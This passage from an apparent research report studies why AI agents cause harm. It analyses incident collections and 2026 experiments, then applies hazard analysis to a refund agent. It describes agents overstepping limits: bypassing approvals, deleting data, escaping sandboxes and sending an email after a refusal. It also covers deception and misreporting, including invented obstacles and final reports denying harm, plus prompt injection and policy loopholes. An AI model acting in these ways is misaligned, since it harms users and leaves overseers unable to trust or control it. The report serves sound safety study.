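- **Unchecked authority (21).** The agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or asked someone to confirm.
- **Goal overreach (10).** The agent left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.
- **Instruction disregard (7).** The agent broke an explicit constraint from its user or owner, such as a code freeze.
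- **Other causes (11).** Two were prompt injections, and nine had rarer causes, a group that includes malicious tools and invented facts.

Seven of 72 is just under 10%. This probably undercounts the incidents in which an agent broke a rule, because each incident has only one label, for the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database and a written rule forbade deletions, the incident can be labelled as a wrong target instead of instruction disregard. The labels are also uncertain. When another AI model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it gave 17 of them a different root cause. Because only seven incidents are labelled as instruction disregard, a few such changes could halve or double the figure.

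### Everyday coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. An AI model read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded records that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a random 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

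Each episode has one or more labels for its form and one or two for its cause. The most common form is violating a developer's constraint, at 38% of episodes. The most common cause is failing to follow a clear instruction, at 36%, while an underspecified instruction is a cause in 15%. In 27% of episodes, the cause was not clear from the conversation.

Many of the broken constraints were minor. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after approval, and the agents did not comply. In 90.5% of all episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

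Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. This suggests that violations can make up most severe failures too, but 11 cases are few, and the study uses the term "constraint violation" loosely. In one case, an agent asked to help set up passwordless login made a configuration change that destroyed existing user accounts. The study classes this as a constraint violation, although it describes the constraint as one that "should have been inferred" once the data loss became visible. Under the sorting procedure, the first loss of accounts would count as a missing rule.

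The 38% also can't be applied directly to the episodes that caused damage. Tang and colleagues report that 25% of the episodes with faulty code damaged the system, which is about 720 episodes, or just over half of the 1,372 that caused any damage. Some of the 720 may also have involved a broken constraint, since labels overlap, but faulty code clearly accounts for a larger share of the damaging episodes than of the complaints.

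Violations made up a larger share of episodes where agents worked more independently. The share was 49% in command-line tools, to which developers tend to delegate broader tasks, and 32% in code editors. The share also rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while breakdowns per developer message became rarer. The researchers suggest one reason may be that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards following a developer's constraints.

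### Translating the categories

Wang, Zhu and colleagues' taxonomy of human-agent failures sorts 695 incidents from two public databases by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. The largest category, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation". The boundary is whatever the user understood they had delegated, so an agent can violate it without breaking a rule. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This counts as a boundary violation because he had asked only for a search, whether or not a rule required the agent to check with him before buying.

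The same taxonomy places agents that ignored rules set in advance under "insufficient control", a category of 81 incidents that also includes an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away and could not stop it from his phone.

The table gives the closest label for each category. Figures in brackets are for the 72 incidents in the wild.

| Collection | Category | Size | Closest label |
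|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Instruction disregard | 8 (7) | Violation |
| | Unchecked authority | 27 (21) | Missing rule or missing permission limit |
| | Wrong target | 25 (23) | Slip or missing rule, sometimes violation |
| | Goal overreach | 27 (10) | Violation if the scope was written down, otherwise missing rule |
| | Prompt injection | 82 (2) | Separate: depends on whether a rule covered untrusted text |
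| | Malicious or altered component | 21 | Does not map |
| | Fabrication, failed recovery, manipulation | 9 | Does not map |
| Tang and colleagues | Constraint violation (form) | 38% | Violation, with some inferred constraints |
| | Failure to follow an instruction (cause) | 36% | Violation |
| | Underspecified instruction (cause) | 15% | Unclear or missing rule |
| | Malformed command (form) | 3% | Slip |
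| | Faulty code or wrong diagnosis (forms) | 18% and 12% | Does not map |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Boundary violation | 261 | Missing rule, or violation if the boundary was written down |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | Partly violation, partly a missing means of stopping the agent |
| Kumar and colleagues | Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | Any of the five |

Acting on the wrong target is a slip if the agent chose one action and carried out another. One agent was supposed to send 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, but got the units wrong and transferred tokens worth a reported $441,000. This was a slip, although a spending limit would have contained the loss.

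Other incidents come from an agent's mistaken belief about its environment. One agent reorganised a user's documents by copying them and then deleting the originals. The originals were empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, so the copies were empty too. The agent carried out its plan as intended, but it had no rule requiring it to check that a copy had content before deleting the original. When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the incident with two commercial coding agents, both deleted the files in all three attempts.

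Their other replications also suggest that chance errors are uncommon. For 208 harmful sessions, they returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. They found an error that the model seldom repeated in only 14 of these sessions. However, they had built the replications around known hazards, which would favour repeatable mistakes over random ones.

In incidents involving unchecked authority, the gap may be in the agent's permissions rather than its instructions. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, this let it bypass the two-person approval required for production changes, and it took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The agent's action was a violation if someone had given it the approval rule,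 but if the rule existed only in a procedure for engineers, the agent had neither an instruction nor a check to stop it.

Prompt injection needs a separate row because an attacker supplies the harmful instruction. If an agent obeys an instruction in an email, the incident counts as a violation only if the agent had a rule against doing so. Otherwise, a rule was missing. Malicious components can cause harm even when an agent follows a good set of rules. For example, a mail tool might secretly copy every message to an outsider.

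Whether an action is labelled a violation can also depend on which facts are available. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that a user has approved and that look appropriate, but that break an organisation's policy because the agent lacks a relevant fact. Suppose an agent has a rule against sending salary data to contractors, and it sends a file to someone whose contractor status appears only in the staff directory. An evaluator would need the directory to record a violation, because the agent's transcript alone would not show one. Access to the directory would help here, but rewriting the rule would not.

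The table has no category for cases where an agent causes harm by following a clear but wrong rule. Such failures are not necessarily rare, since they are easy to miss. To recognise one, an investigator has to read the rule and judge it harmful. A customer refused a refund for a dangerous heater might blame the shop's policy and not see an agent failure at all.

### Bounds on compliant harm

These mappings are too loose to give a single figure, but they can give a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound counts only the category that points most clearly to a gap in the rules. The upper bound counts every incident that the collection does not record as a broken rule. It includes slips because they don't lower an adherence score either.

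| Collection | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, 72 harms in the wild | 29% | 90% |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, 95 incidents from the full catalogue, without prompt injection, malicious components or manipulation | 28% | 92% |
| Tang and colleagues, 16,118 episodes | 15% | 62% |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 695 incidents | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 487 records | At least 80 points below the upper bound | No usable figure |

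For the 72 harms in the wild, the lower bound is the 21 cases of unchecked authority, a category the labellers could use only when no other cause, including instruction disregard, applied. The upper bound is 65, which is every case except the seven of instruction disregard.

For the coding sessions, the lower bound is 15%, the share of episodes with an underspecified instruction. The upper bound is 62%, because the other 38% have a constraint violation. About 8% of episodes involve a failure to follow a clear instruction but are not labeled as constraint violations. Counting these as violations would reduce the upper bound to about 53%.

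Because one incident can have several labels, calculating a useful lower bound for the 695 incidents requires an extra assumption. If every broken rule appears under insufficient control, at most 81 of the 261 boundary violations involved a broken rule. In at least 180 incidents, or 26% of the total, the agent would then have exceeded what the user had delegated without breaking a rule. The assumption is generous, since a broken rule could also appear in other categories, and without it the lower bound is zero.

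The range in the last row is wide because Kumar and colleagues code cautiously. They record a guardrail only if a source mentions it, and they code missing information as "unknown" instead of assuming that no guardrail existed. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how controls performed. Even with complete information on the other 97, the bounds would be 80 percentage points apart.

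Applying the same rule to ROGUE-AI would remove its lower bound too. Its labellers chose the best-fitting cause based on a summary of each report, so they could have labelled an incident as unchecked authority only because no journalist had mentioned the rule the agent broke.

A working estimate is that 61% of real-world harms were compliant harm, meaning that the agent broke no rule. This counts all 44 incidents of wrong target and unchecked authority as compliant harm, and no others. The estimate is too high if several of the agents that hit a wrong target also broke a rule, and too low if some cases of goal overreach broke no written limit. It suggests that compliant harm is probably the larger part of publicised, serious harm, but the evidence doesn't establish a majority.

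### Why the counts disagree

The collections disagree partly because they treat different things as failures. Tang and colleagues count an episode in which a developer has to repeat "stop asking me for confirmation", but no newspaper would report it. The press usually reports an incident because someone has lost data or money, and data loss is the most common harm in ROGUE-AI's 72 cases.

Severity can't explain everything, however. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined users' GitHub reports of problems with AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, rating 326 of them high or critical. These harms are serious, as in ROGUE-AI, yet constraint violations are among the dominant risks, along with destructive operations, authorisation bypasses and deception.

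Much of the remaining difference probably comes from relying on users to report failures. A user whose agent ignored an instruction has an obvious complaint for the vendor, while one who forgot to set a limit may blame themselves or not notice for a long time. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose an expensive database without mentioning the price, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when about $30 would have been enough. The developer did report this incident, but the conversation had contained nothing to object to at the time.

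Tang and colleagues count an episode in the coding sessions only if the developer objected. Their filter rejected about 13,800 candidate records, of which about 2,100 described an agent doing something unrequested without visible dissatisfaction from the developer. Many of these actions were probably harmless, but the filter would also remove a harmful one that nobody had noticed yet. The researchers acknowledge that violations and overreach tend to provoke objections, while developers may quietly fix small coding errors themselves.

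The rule for selecting incidents can almost completely determine how much harm a catalogue attributes to agents that followed their rules. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. That criterion excludes an honest agent that paid a refund twice. The catalogue is useful for studying overreach and deception, but its selection rule keeps the proportion of harm from compliant agents close to zero.

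Finally, the collections differ in how much they record about the rules. In a coding session, the developer's instructions are usually part of the conversation, so a reader can see when the agent breaks one. Public reports seldom include the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its agent) or the conversation before the harmful action, so ROGUE-AI probably undercounts violations. The session logs can also be incomplete, because developers can keep rules in separate files that the logs do not reproduce.

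The 72 publicised harms are the more relevant sample for an agent that can delete data or spend money, although they are an undercount. The coding sessions are a better guide to how often agents ignore instructions in ordinary work. They show that a high adherence score is hard to achieve and worth measuring, even if it misses much of the serious harm.

### What an incident report would need to contain

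To measure the share of compliant harm, investigators would have to apply the sorting procedure to each incident, and current reports rarely let them. A sufficient report would contain:

- **The rules in force at the moment of the action.** This means the exact text of the system prompt, the user's instructions and any rule files, together with the enforced checks and any exemptions.
- **The rules still available to the agent.** An assistant built on the OpenClaw software had an instruction only to suggest deletions. It lost the instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The user had set a rule, but the model no longer had it.
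- **The action selected and the action carried out.** A log of both separates a slip from a deliberate choice.
- **The facts the agent had seen.** These show whether it could have known that a rule applied.
- **Its permissions.** Kumar and colleagues could not establish the level of tool access for any of their 487 records.
- **The points of human involvement.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that neither of their source databases recorded whether an approval step existed or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm.
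- **Evidence that somebody knew of the danger beforehand.** This shows whether a missing rule was foreseeable.
- **The damage, taken from the affected system.** The agent's own account is unreliable. In ROGUE-AI's tests, the final message of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The exact command is especially important. In ROGUE-AI's reconstruction of the Replit deletion, the agent runs a project's ordinary tests, which rebuild a table in a database shared with the live site. Two readers shown only the test command might not call it a breach of the freeze, but they would if they knew what the tests did to the database. If the real deletion happened this way, its label would depend on whether the agent had seen the database settings.

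The reports would also have to come from a sample not selected for newsworthiness or complaints. An organisation could build one by recording every harm it discovers in its own deployment, including those in which the agent did as it was told, though this would still miss undiscovered harms. If the labels were correct, a random sample of about 100 recorded harms would be enough to estimate the share in which the agent did as it was told to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

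Labelling is likely to be the harder part. The two experts in Tang and colleagues' study gave the same cause for only 65% of the episodes they both examined, and the AI model agreed with the answer they settled on in 72%. They worked from conversations alone, often without seeing the state of the project. A fuller record should improve agreement, but organisations should still publish how often their labellers disagreed.

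## What agents do when the rules are silent, vague or contradictory

Incident collections contain only the gaps in the rules that led to harm, because nobody files a report when an agent meets a situation its rules don't cover and acts sensibly anyway. A missing rule causes harm only if the agent's own judgement fails to make up for it, so any estimate of harm from incomplete rules has to account for how often that judgement fails.

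Experiments can measure this more directly because the researchers know what they left out. In experiments published in 2026, agents handled a loosely worded aim better than an unclear target. When the target was unclear, most agents that acted chose the wrong one. Agents seldom became more careful when a mistake would have been serious.

### The case for judgement and the case for written rules

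Anthropic relies heavily on judgement to guide its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating judgement and values that it applies in context. The company's previous constitution listed standalone principles. Anthropic now explains its reasons as well, and it told Fortune (2026) that models facing new situations must "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

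This is a good argument where rules are missing, because nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't thought of. The refund agent had a 30-day rule but no explanation of it. If the shop had explained that the purpose was to pay each customer exactly what it owed them, a capable model might have checked the order for an earlier payment.

Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, and its constitution contains some. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that many parts of the document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities and sets hard constraints.

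OpenAI puts more weight on written guidance. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company publishes a long document on model behaviour instead of trusting its models to work everything out from "be helpful and safe". What counts as helpful and safe depends on values, unlike mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is a right answer to find. A model doesn't learn which trade-off the people concerned would choose just by becoming more intelligent. It also rarely knows a user's full situation, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. OpenAI therefore expects that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and act more independently.

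The companies' approaches differ less than this suggests. OpenAI doubts that explicit rules can capture everything that matters, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on skills such as avoiding bad surprises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also includes guidance for cases that other instructions don't cover. A model should consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording, but should never pursue goals that the request neither states nor implies. If the user's aims are unclear and the model can take actions, it should limit irreversible harm. Before longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on the permitted sub-goals, the acceptable side effects and when the model must stop and ask. For example, a model asked to clear out an inbox should show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and archive old promotions instead of deleting them.

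Those passages date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to them.

Instructions like these work even in situations nobody foresaw, but the agent has to notice that something is unclear, then either work out the answer or ask for it. An agent may be good at one of these skills and poor at the others, so "good judgement" is too coarse a description to test.

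### Rules that fail under ordinary requests

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent to handle a particular service such as email or a smart home. For *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected all 13,433 skills on the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent software in March 2026. They kept the 402 that declared explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and came with working code.

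Their program turned each rule into a path that should never appear in the agent's log. For example, "Deletes require user confirmation" became a path from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. An AI model wrote plausible requests and varied them, the agent carried them out in a sandbox, and the program searched the logs for forbidden paths. It found at least one forbidden path in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%).

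That is the share of skills in which a determined search found a failure, so the chance that any one request goes wrong is presumably much lower. The program tried up to 50 scenarios per skill, ran each three times and merged the logs to catch the worst case. Some simulated users made claims the agent couldn't check, such as that someone else had already approved the action. Li and colleagues count these claims as benign because real users talk this way too. The researchers reported problems in 26 of the skills to their maintainers and to the marketplace, which had confirmed three by the time the paper was submitted.

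A second AI model rated every rule for clarity. In 46 of the 120 skills, it rated every rule as well written. One highly rated rule required the agent to inform the user about any action in a "critical domain", ask for confirmation and wait for explicit approval, but nobody had defined a critical domain or explicit approval. So a rule can look clear to an AI model and still fail in use. To know whether highly rated rules carry less risk, we would also need the ratings for the 282 skills in which the search found nothing.

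Li and colleagues traced the failures to six defects, which can occur together. Two of them bear most directly on incomplete rules.

**Incomplete scope** means that a rule protects some operations but leaves equally sensitive ones in the same skill open. A skill for managing remote servers required confirmation before the agent added a server, but not before it removed one or changed file permissions. Agents followed such rules exactly and carried out the uncovered operations without asking. This is the simplest kind of missing rule, and agents should be able to fill the gap easily by using judgement, since a rule about adding servers strongly suggests that removing them is sensitive too.

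Sometimes the written rule is complete but the check that enforces it is not. A smart-home skill required the agent to confirm before locking or unlocking any door. When a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it did so without confirming, because the check covered only one of the two commands that could open the lock. Two readers would agree that this broke the written rule, so it is a violation, but the skill's design made it likely.

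When a rule doesn't define terms such as "confirm", "verify" and "sensitive", the agent has to supply a meaning. One agent treated a user's mention of a software package by name as verification of where it came from. In another case, a skill for Google's office software required confirmation before the agent sent an email. The agent asked for a subject and body, showed a summary and asked for approval. The user answered, "I'm not going to generate that content." The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had implicitly confirmed by supplying the subject and body earlier. The skill didn't specify that only a "yes" after the summary counts as confirmation, or what the agent should do after a refusal.

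An AI model played the user in this test, and its reply sounds more like a model declining to write something than a customer cancelling an email. Still, it clearly wasn't a yes. Under the sorting procedure, this is probably a violation, even though a definition of "confirm" might have prevented it.

The other four defects are:

- **The wrong setting.** The author assumed a person at a keyboard. A document-management skill required confirmation "in interactive mode". The agent, which was running on its own, treated the rule as satisfied because its condition never arose, and deleted the document.
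- **Missing resources.** A security-audit skill told the agent to run a script that its authors had not included. The agent wrote a replacement and ran that, although nobody had reviewed it.
- **Detached warnings.** In 10 skills, the safety rules came in a late section, after instructions that the agent had already begun to follow.
- **Contradictions.** A payment skill prohibited collecting sensitive personal data, but its own sign-up process needed a name, an email address and a phone number. Faced with such conflicts, agents followed whichever rule came first or fitted the task best, and reported that they had kept both.

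Li and colleagues call all of these specification violations, but only some are violations as this report uses the term. An agent that overlooks a clear warning on the last page has broken a rule, but one that removes a server without asking has not. The 120 skills therefore can't be used as a count of either violations or compliant harm.

The researchers also acknowledge that their method cannot detect a guardrail that is missing from the specification. They did add a few general checks to every skill, such as one for unconfirmed deletions, so the count may include some unwritten rules. How they chose the skills matters more, because the sample excluded skills with no safety rules.

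### Acting on the wrong thing

An experiment can test how agents handle silence more directly by deleting information from a request and leaving everything else the same. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 32 versions of each request, which combine four levels of clarity about what the user wants done, four about which object the user means, and two levels of possible damage. The clearest version names one exact object, while a vague one might ask for "the old one" when several objects fit.

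Ji and colleagues ran the 2,208 requests on five combinations of model and agent software, with approval prompts switched off. They defined one correct action for each task, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run. Depending on the combination, agents acted on a wrong target in 13% to 32% of runs and acted more broadly or destructively than necessary in 25% to 44%. Between 27% and 46% of runs had at least one of these faults.

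Of the runs in which the agent took action, 56% to 68% had a fault. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, which overstates how often faults occurred.

The next table also covers only runs in which the agent acted, with all five combinations pooled.

| Version of the request | Correct and no broader than needed | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target clearest | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
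| Target vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intention clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intention vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Little possible damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Great possible damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Vague targets did far more harm than vague intentions. Agents still acted in about 60% of the runs with the vaguest targets, but they completed the task correctly in only about 5% of all such runs. Even when the request named the target exactly, nearly a third of the actions were too broad.

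Poor reasoning alone doesn't explain the 8.6%. If "the old one" fits three branches equally well and nothing in the files singles one out, an agent can't work out which branch is meant, however well it reasons, so the sensible response is to ask.

The agents' lack of reaction to danger is harder to excuse. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems. OpenAI tells its models to be more careful with irreversible actions, and most people would expect the same of an employee. The requests had only two levels of possible damage, which is a weaker test than the four levels of the other two variables, but the effect was close to zero for all five combinations.

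Agents also overreached most often in two kinds of work, going too far in 77% of runs on infrastructure settings and 60% of runs on deployment and traffic, compared with 14% to 38% in the other seven areas. A change to a shared setting affects more than the object the user had in mind. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

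The benchmark counts only one action per task as correct, so some of the recorded faults may have been defensible choices. Also, nobody checked the agents' commands, whereas someone would in many real deployments.

### Asking is different from guessing well

To ask which branch to delete, an agent only has to recognise that it doesn't know. In UnderSpecBench, some agents asked far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 44.5% of its runs with a question when working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7% of its runs in another program, OpenCode.

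DeepSeek-v4 also completed the most tasks correctly, at 36.8% of runs against 21.4% for Haiku in Claude Code. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would rank it first, even though it had the highest rates of wrong targets and excessive actions. If runs that ended in a question are counted too, Haiku leads with 66% to DeepSeek-v4's 39%. That total somewhat overstates Haiku's performance, since some of its questions must have been unnecessary.

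How often a model asks the user a question depends partly on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a ready-made way to ask the user questions. If so, organisations could get their existing models to ask more often.

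The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage hardly affected how often they asked. As intentions became vaguer, the rate for Haiku in Claude Code rose to 63% at the third level and then fell to 50% at the vaguest. The researchers think it fell because an agent has an obvious question to ask when several objects match, but nothing specific to ask about when the request is thoroughly vague.

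Asking helps when a missing rule makes the request ambiguous, but many missing rules don't. In the double refund, the customer's request was clear and concerned one order, so the agent had no candidates to choose between. The only sign of trouble was an earlier payment that nobody had told the agent to look for.

Asking questions also has drawbacks. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, which suggests that many barely read them. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything. The agent must also act on the reply. The one that sent the unwanted email did so even though it had asked the right question at the right moment.

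### Policies with several defensible readings

Asking the customer doesn't help when the company's own policy is unclear. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Amazon's return policy, which requires most returned products to be in original or unused condition but doesn't define "unused". The test combines 40 return cases, each depending on at least one such ambiguity, with 10 simulated customers. Four models each handled all 400 resulting scenarios. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and referral to a human.

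All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. Four-way agreement is a demanding standard, so agreement between pairs of models is a fairer measure. In a subsample, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed on 21.1% of scenarios, and pairs of models from different developers agreed on 26.7% on average. Two models drawing outcomes at random from the overall mix would have agreed about 20% of the time, so the policy text and the case facts did surprisingly little to make the models agree.

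The same model often produced different outcomes from one run to the next. Across three runs, pairs of outcomes matched 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 34.2% for GPT-5. The simulated customer's words also varied between runs, which accounts for some of the inconsistency.

Two human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible in 10 of the cases, which suggests that the agents' disagreement was not simply a failure of judgement. These cases had no correct answer to infer. An adherence test would pass an agent whether it refunded the customer or refused.

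The policy didn't settle these cases, and outcomes varied with the agent's instructions and the customer's personality. Agents told to be direct refused more refunds than agents told to be very helpful. Extraverted and anxious customers got slightly better results than agreeable ones, though the correlations were weak. A retailer presumably wouldn't want either factor to determine who gets a refund.

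Only the retailer can decide what "unused" means. The agents could have asked by referring the case to a human, but they did so in only 16% of conversations.

On 80 scenarios, Borkakoty and colleagues also compared the original policy with a clarified version and with a strict rule that dictated the resolution. The clarified version had the best average score on every aspect they measured. An AI model awarded the scores, and human annotators gave identical marks on the five-point scales only 23% of the time, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The result suggests that policy owners should define the disputed term and let the agent apply it, which is a compromise between the two positions on judgement and rules.

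### When no honest reply satisfies every rule

Rules can also conflict so that only a lie will satisfy them all. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, set up such conflicts for GPT-4o in the role of a bank employee who had to help customers but could not carry out their request. The researchers then ruled out its honest replies one at a time. They removed the billing data, then barred the agent from stepping out of character, from citing bank policy and finally from taking back anything it had said. A second AI model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

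When all the honest replies were available, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns. It often got out of difficulty by disclosing data from its instructions (62 times) or dropping its character (26 times). When more of these options were unavailable, it invented technical problems in six of eight 60-turn sessions. In a separate run, it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module" that its instructions never mentioned.

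The researchers report that, at the tightest level, only a fabricated reply satisfied every constraint. An evaluator scoring the agent on those constraints would have given it full marks for deceiving the customer and a lower score for answering honestly.

The evidence comes from only one older model, and the pressure was artificial. The researchers built up the instructions in stages, and two of the early stages allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at fabrication. That weakens their claim that the behaviour was spontaneous, although those additions alone did not produce it. The agent began inventing things between turns 11 and 32, by which point many customer conversations would have ended.

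Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether supplying the correct billing data would stop the agent from inventing information. The agent used the data if they supplied it before the first invention, but ignored it and kept inventing if they supplied it after three or more turns of invention. They ran each condition only once, so the test needs repeating.

One of their agents, playing a compliance officer, invented nothing at a level where agents in the other four departments did, because its formal manner still allowed it to say that it was not authorised to comment. A simple remedy may be to write rules that always allow agents at least one honest reply, such as "I can't help with this here".

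### Which gaps a better model could close

A more capable model should help most when it can work out the answer from the information it has. It could apply a rule about adding servers to removing them, or notice an earlier refund in the order record. If only a person knows the answer, as with the choice between three old branches, a more capable model can at best ask at a better time. When rules contradict each other, the agent can only choose which one to break and admit it, and fixing the rules is up to whoever wrote them.

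Evidence that newer models do better in practice is thin. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time on these tests and attributes only a small part of it to judging older models by newer policies. The Model Spec includes the guidance on unclear requests, so some of the progress may carry over to gaps in the rules. But the tests measure compliance with a written text, so their results are also adherence scores.

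The only direct comparison of model generations in these experiments gave mixed results. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on most measures of how it handled conversations about returns, but its decisions were about half as consistent. A more capable model can also use its ability to find gaps in the rules instead of filling them. Borkakoty and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.5 solved an airline-booking task in another benchmark by using a loophole in the airline's policy, a solution that was valid under the rules but that the benchmark's designers had not intended.

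All these experiments used models that are small or now old. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. The strongest current models probably make fewer wrong guesses than these figures suggest, but someone would have to repeat UnderSpecBench to find out how many fewer, and whether the models now hesitate when a mistake would do serious damage. Until then, anyone deploying an agent should expect it to ask about some of the visible gaps in a request, and to act without hesitation when nothing in the request looks unusual.

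## Finding the missing rules by hazard analysis

An agent that acts without hesitation on an ordinary-looking request needs the right rule in advance, so somebody has to look for missing rules before deployment. Engineers do this through hazard analysis, in which they start with the losses that the organisation wants to avoid and work back to the actions that could cause them. This can reveal dangers that the rule writers never considered, which an analyst can't find by reading the existing rules.

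### Why reading the rules is not enough

*Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled two valves, one for a catalyst and one for cooling water. If anything became abnormal, the computer had to leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

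Anyone reading that instruction would probably have approved it, because changing nothing when something is wrong sounds cautious. The instruction doesn't mention heat, so the danger is much easier to see if the analyst starts from an overheated reactor and asks which commands, given or withheld, could cause it. Chen and Motet's remedy is to require the computer to open the water valve after opening the catalyst valve. Under the sorting procedure, the original instruction was a wrong rule, because it clearly applied and led to harm. Hazard analysis can therefore expose wrong rules as well as missing ones.

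The refund agent's four rules have the same problem. They are short, clear and consistent with each other, but none of them mentions earlier refunds. Even a decision table, which lists every combination of the conditions in the rules, would therefore have no column for earlier refunds.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed for systems in which software and people make decisions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats a system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams or programs. Each controller gives commands, called control actions, to whatever it controls, and receives feedback about the results. Accidents can happen when a controller gives a command at the wrong moment or doesn't give one that is needed.

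The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Take each control action and describe the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Find out what could cause each unsafe action, and what could cause harm even if the controller gave the right command.

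The analyst rewrites each hazard or unsafe action as a constraint that rules it out. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart. For an AI agent, constraints on its actions become candidate rules.

### The shop's losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what they value, and treating the absence of each thing they value as a loss. The list should include people who have no say in the design. Dobbe describes how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. He argues that the system's designers should have considered what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health.

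For refunds and deliveries, the shop has two main losses to avoid: it could pay money that it doesn't owe, or a customer could go without money or goods that the shop does owe. Four hazards lead to these losses:

- **Overpayment:** the shop can pay out more on an order than it still owes.
- **Wrong account:** a refund is on its way to somebody other than the buyer.
- **Wrong address:** a parcel is on its way to an address that the buyer did not choose.
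- **Unpaid claim:** the shop owes a refund and nobody is going to pay it.

Each hazard describes a state of the whole system without naming its cause. "The agent misreads the order record" would be a poor entry, because it would lead the analyst to overlook overpayments with other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against words such as "unsafe" and "accidental", which don't specify what must not happen, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

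### Who controls what

Suppose the shop's control structure is as follows:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Write the agent's rules | Complaints and monthly totals |
| Supervisor | Approves or refuses refunds above £200; can also pay refunds by hand | The agent's requests |
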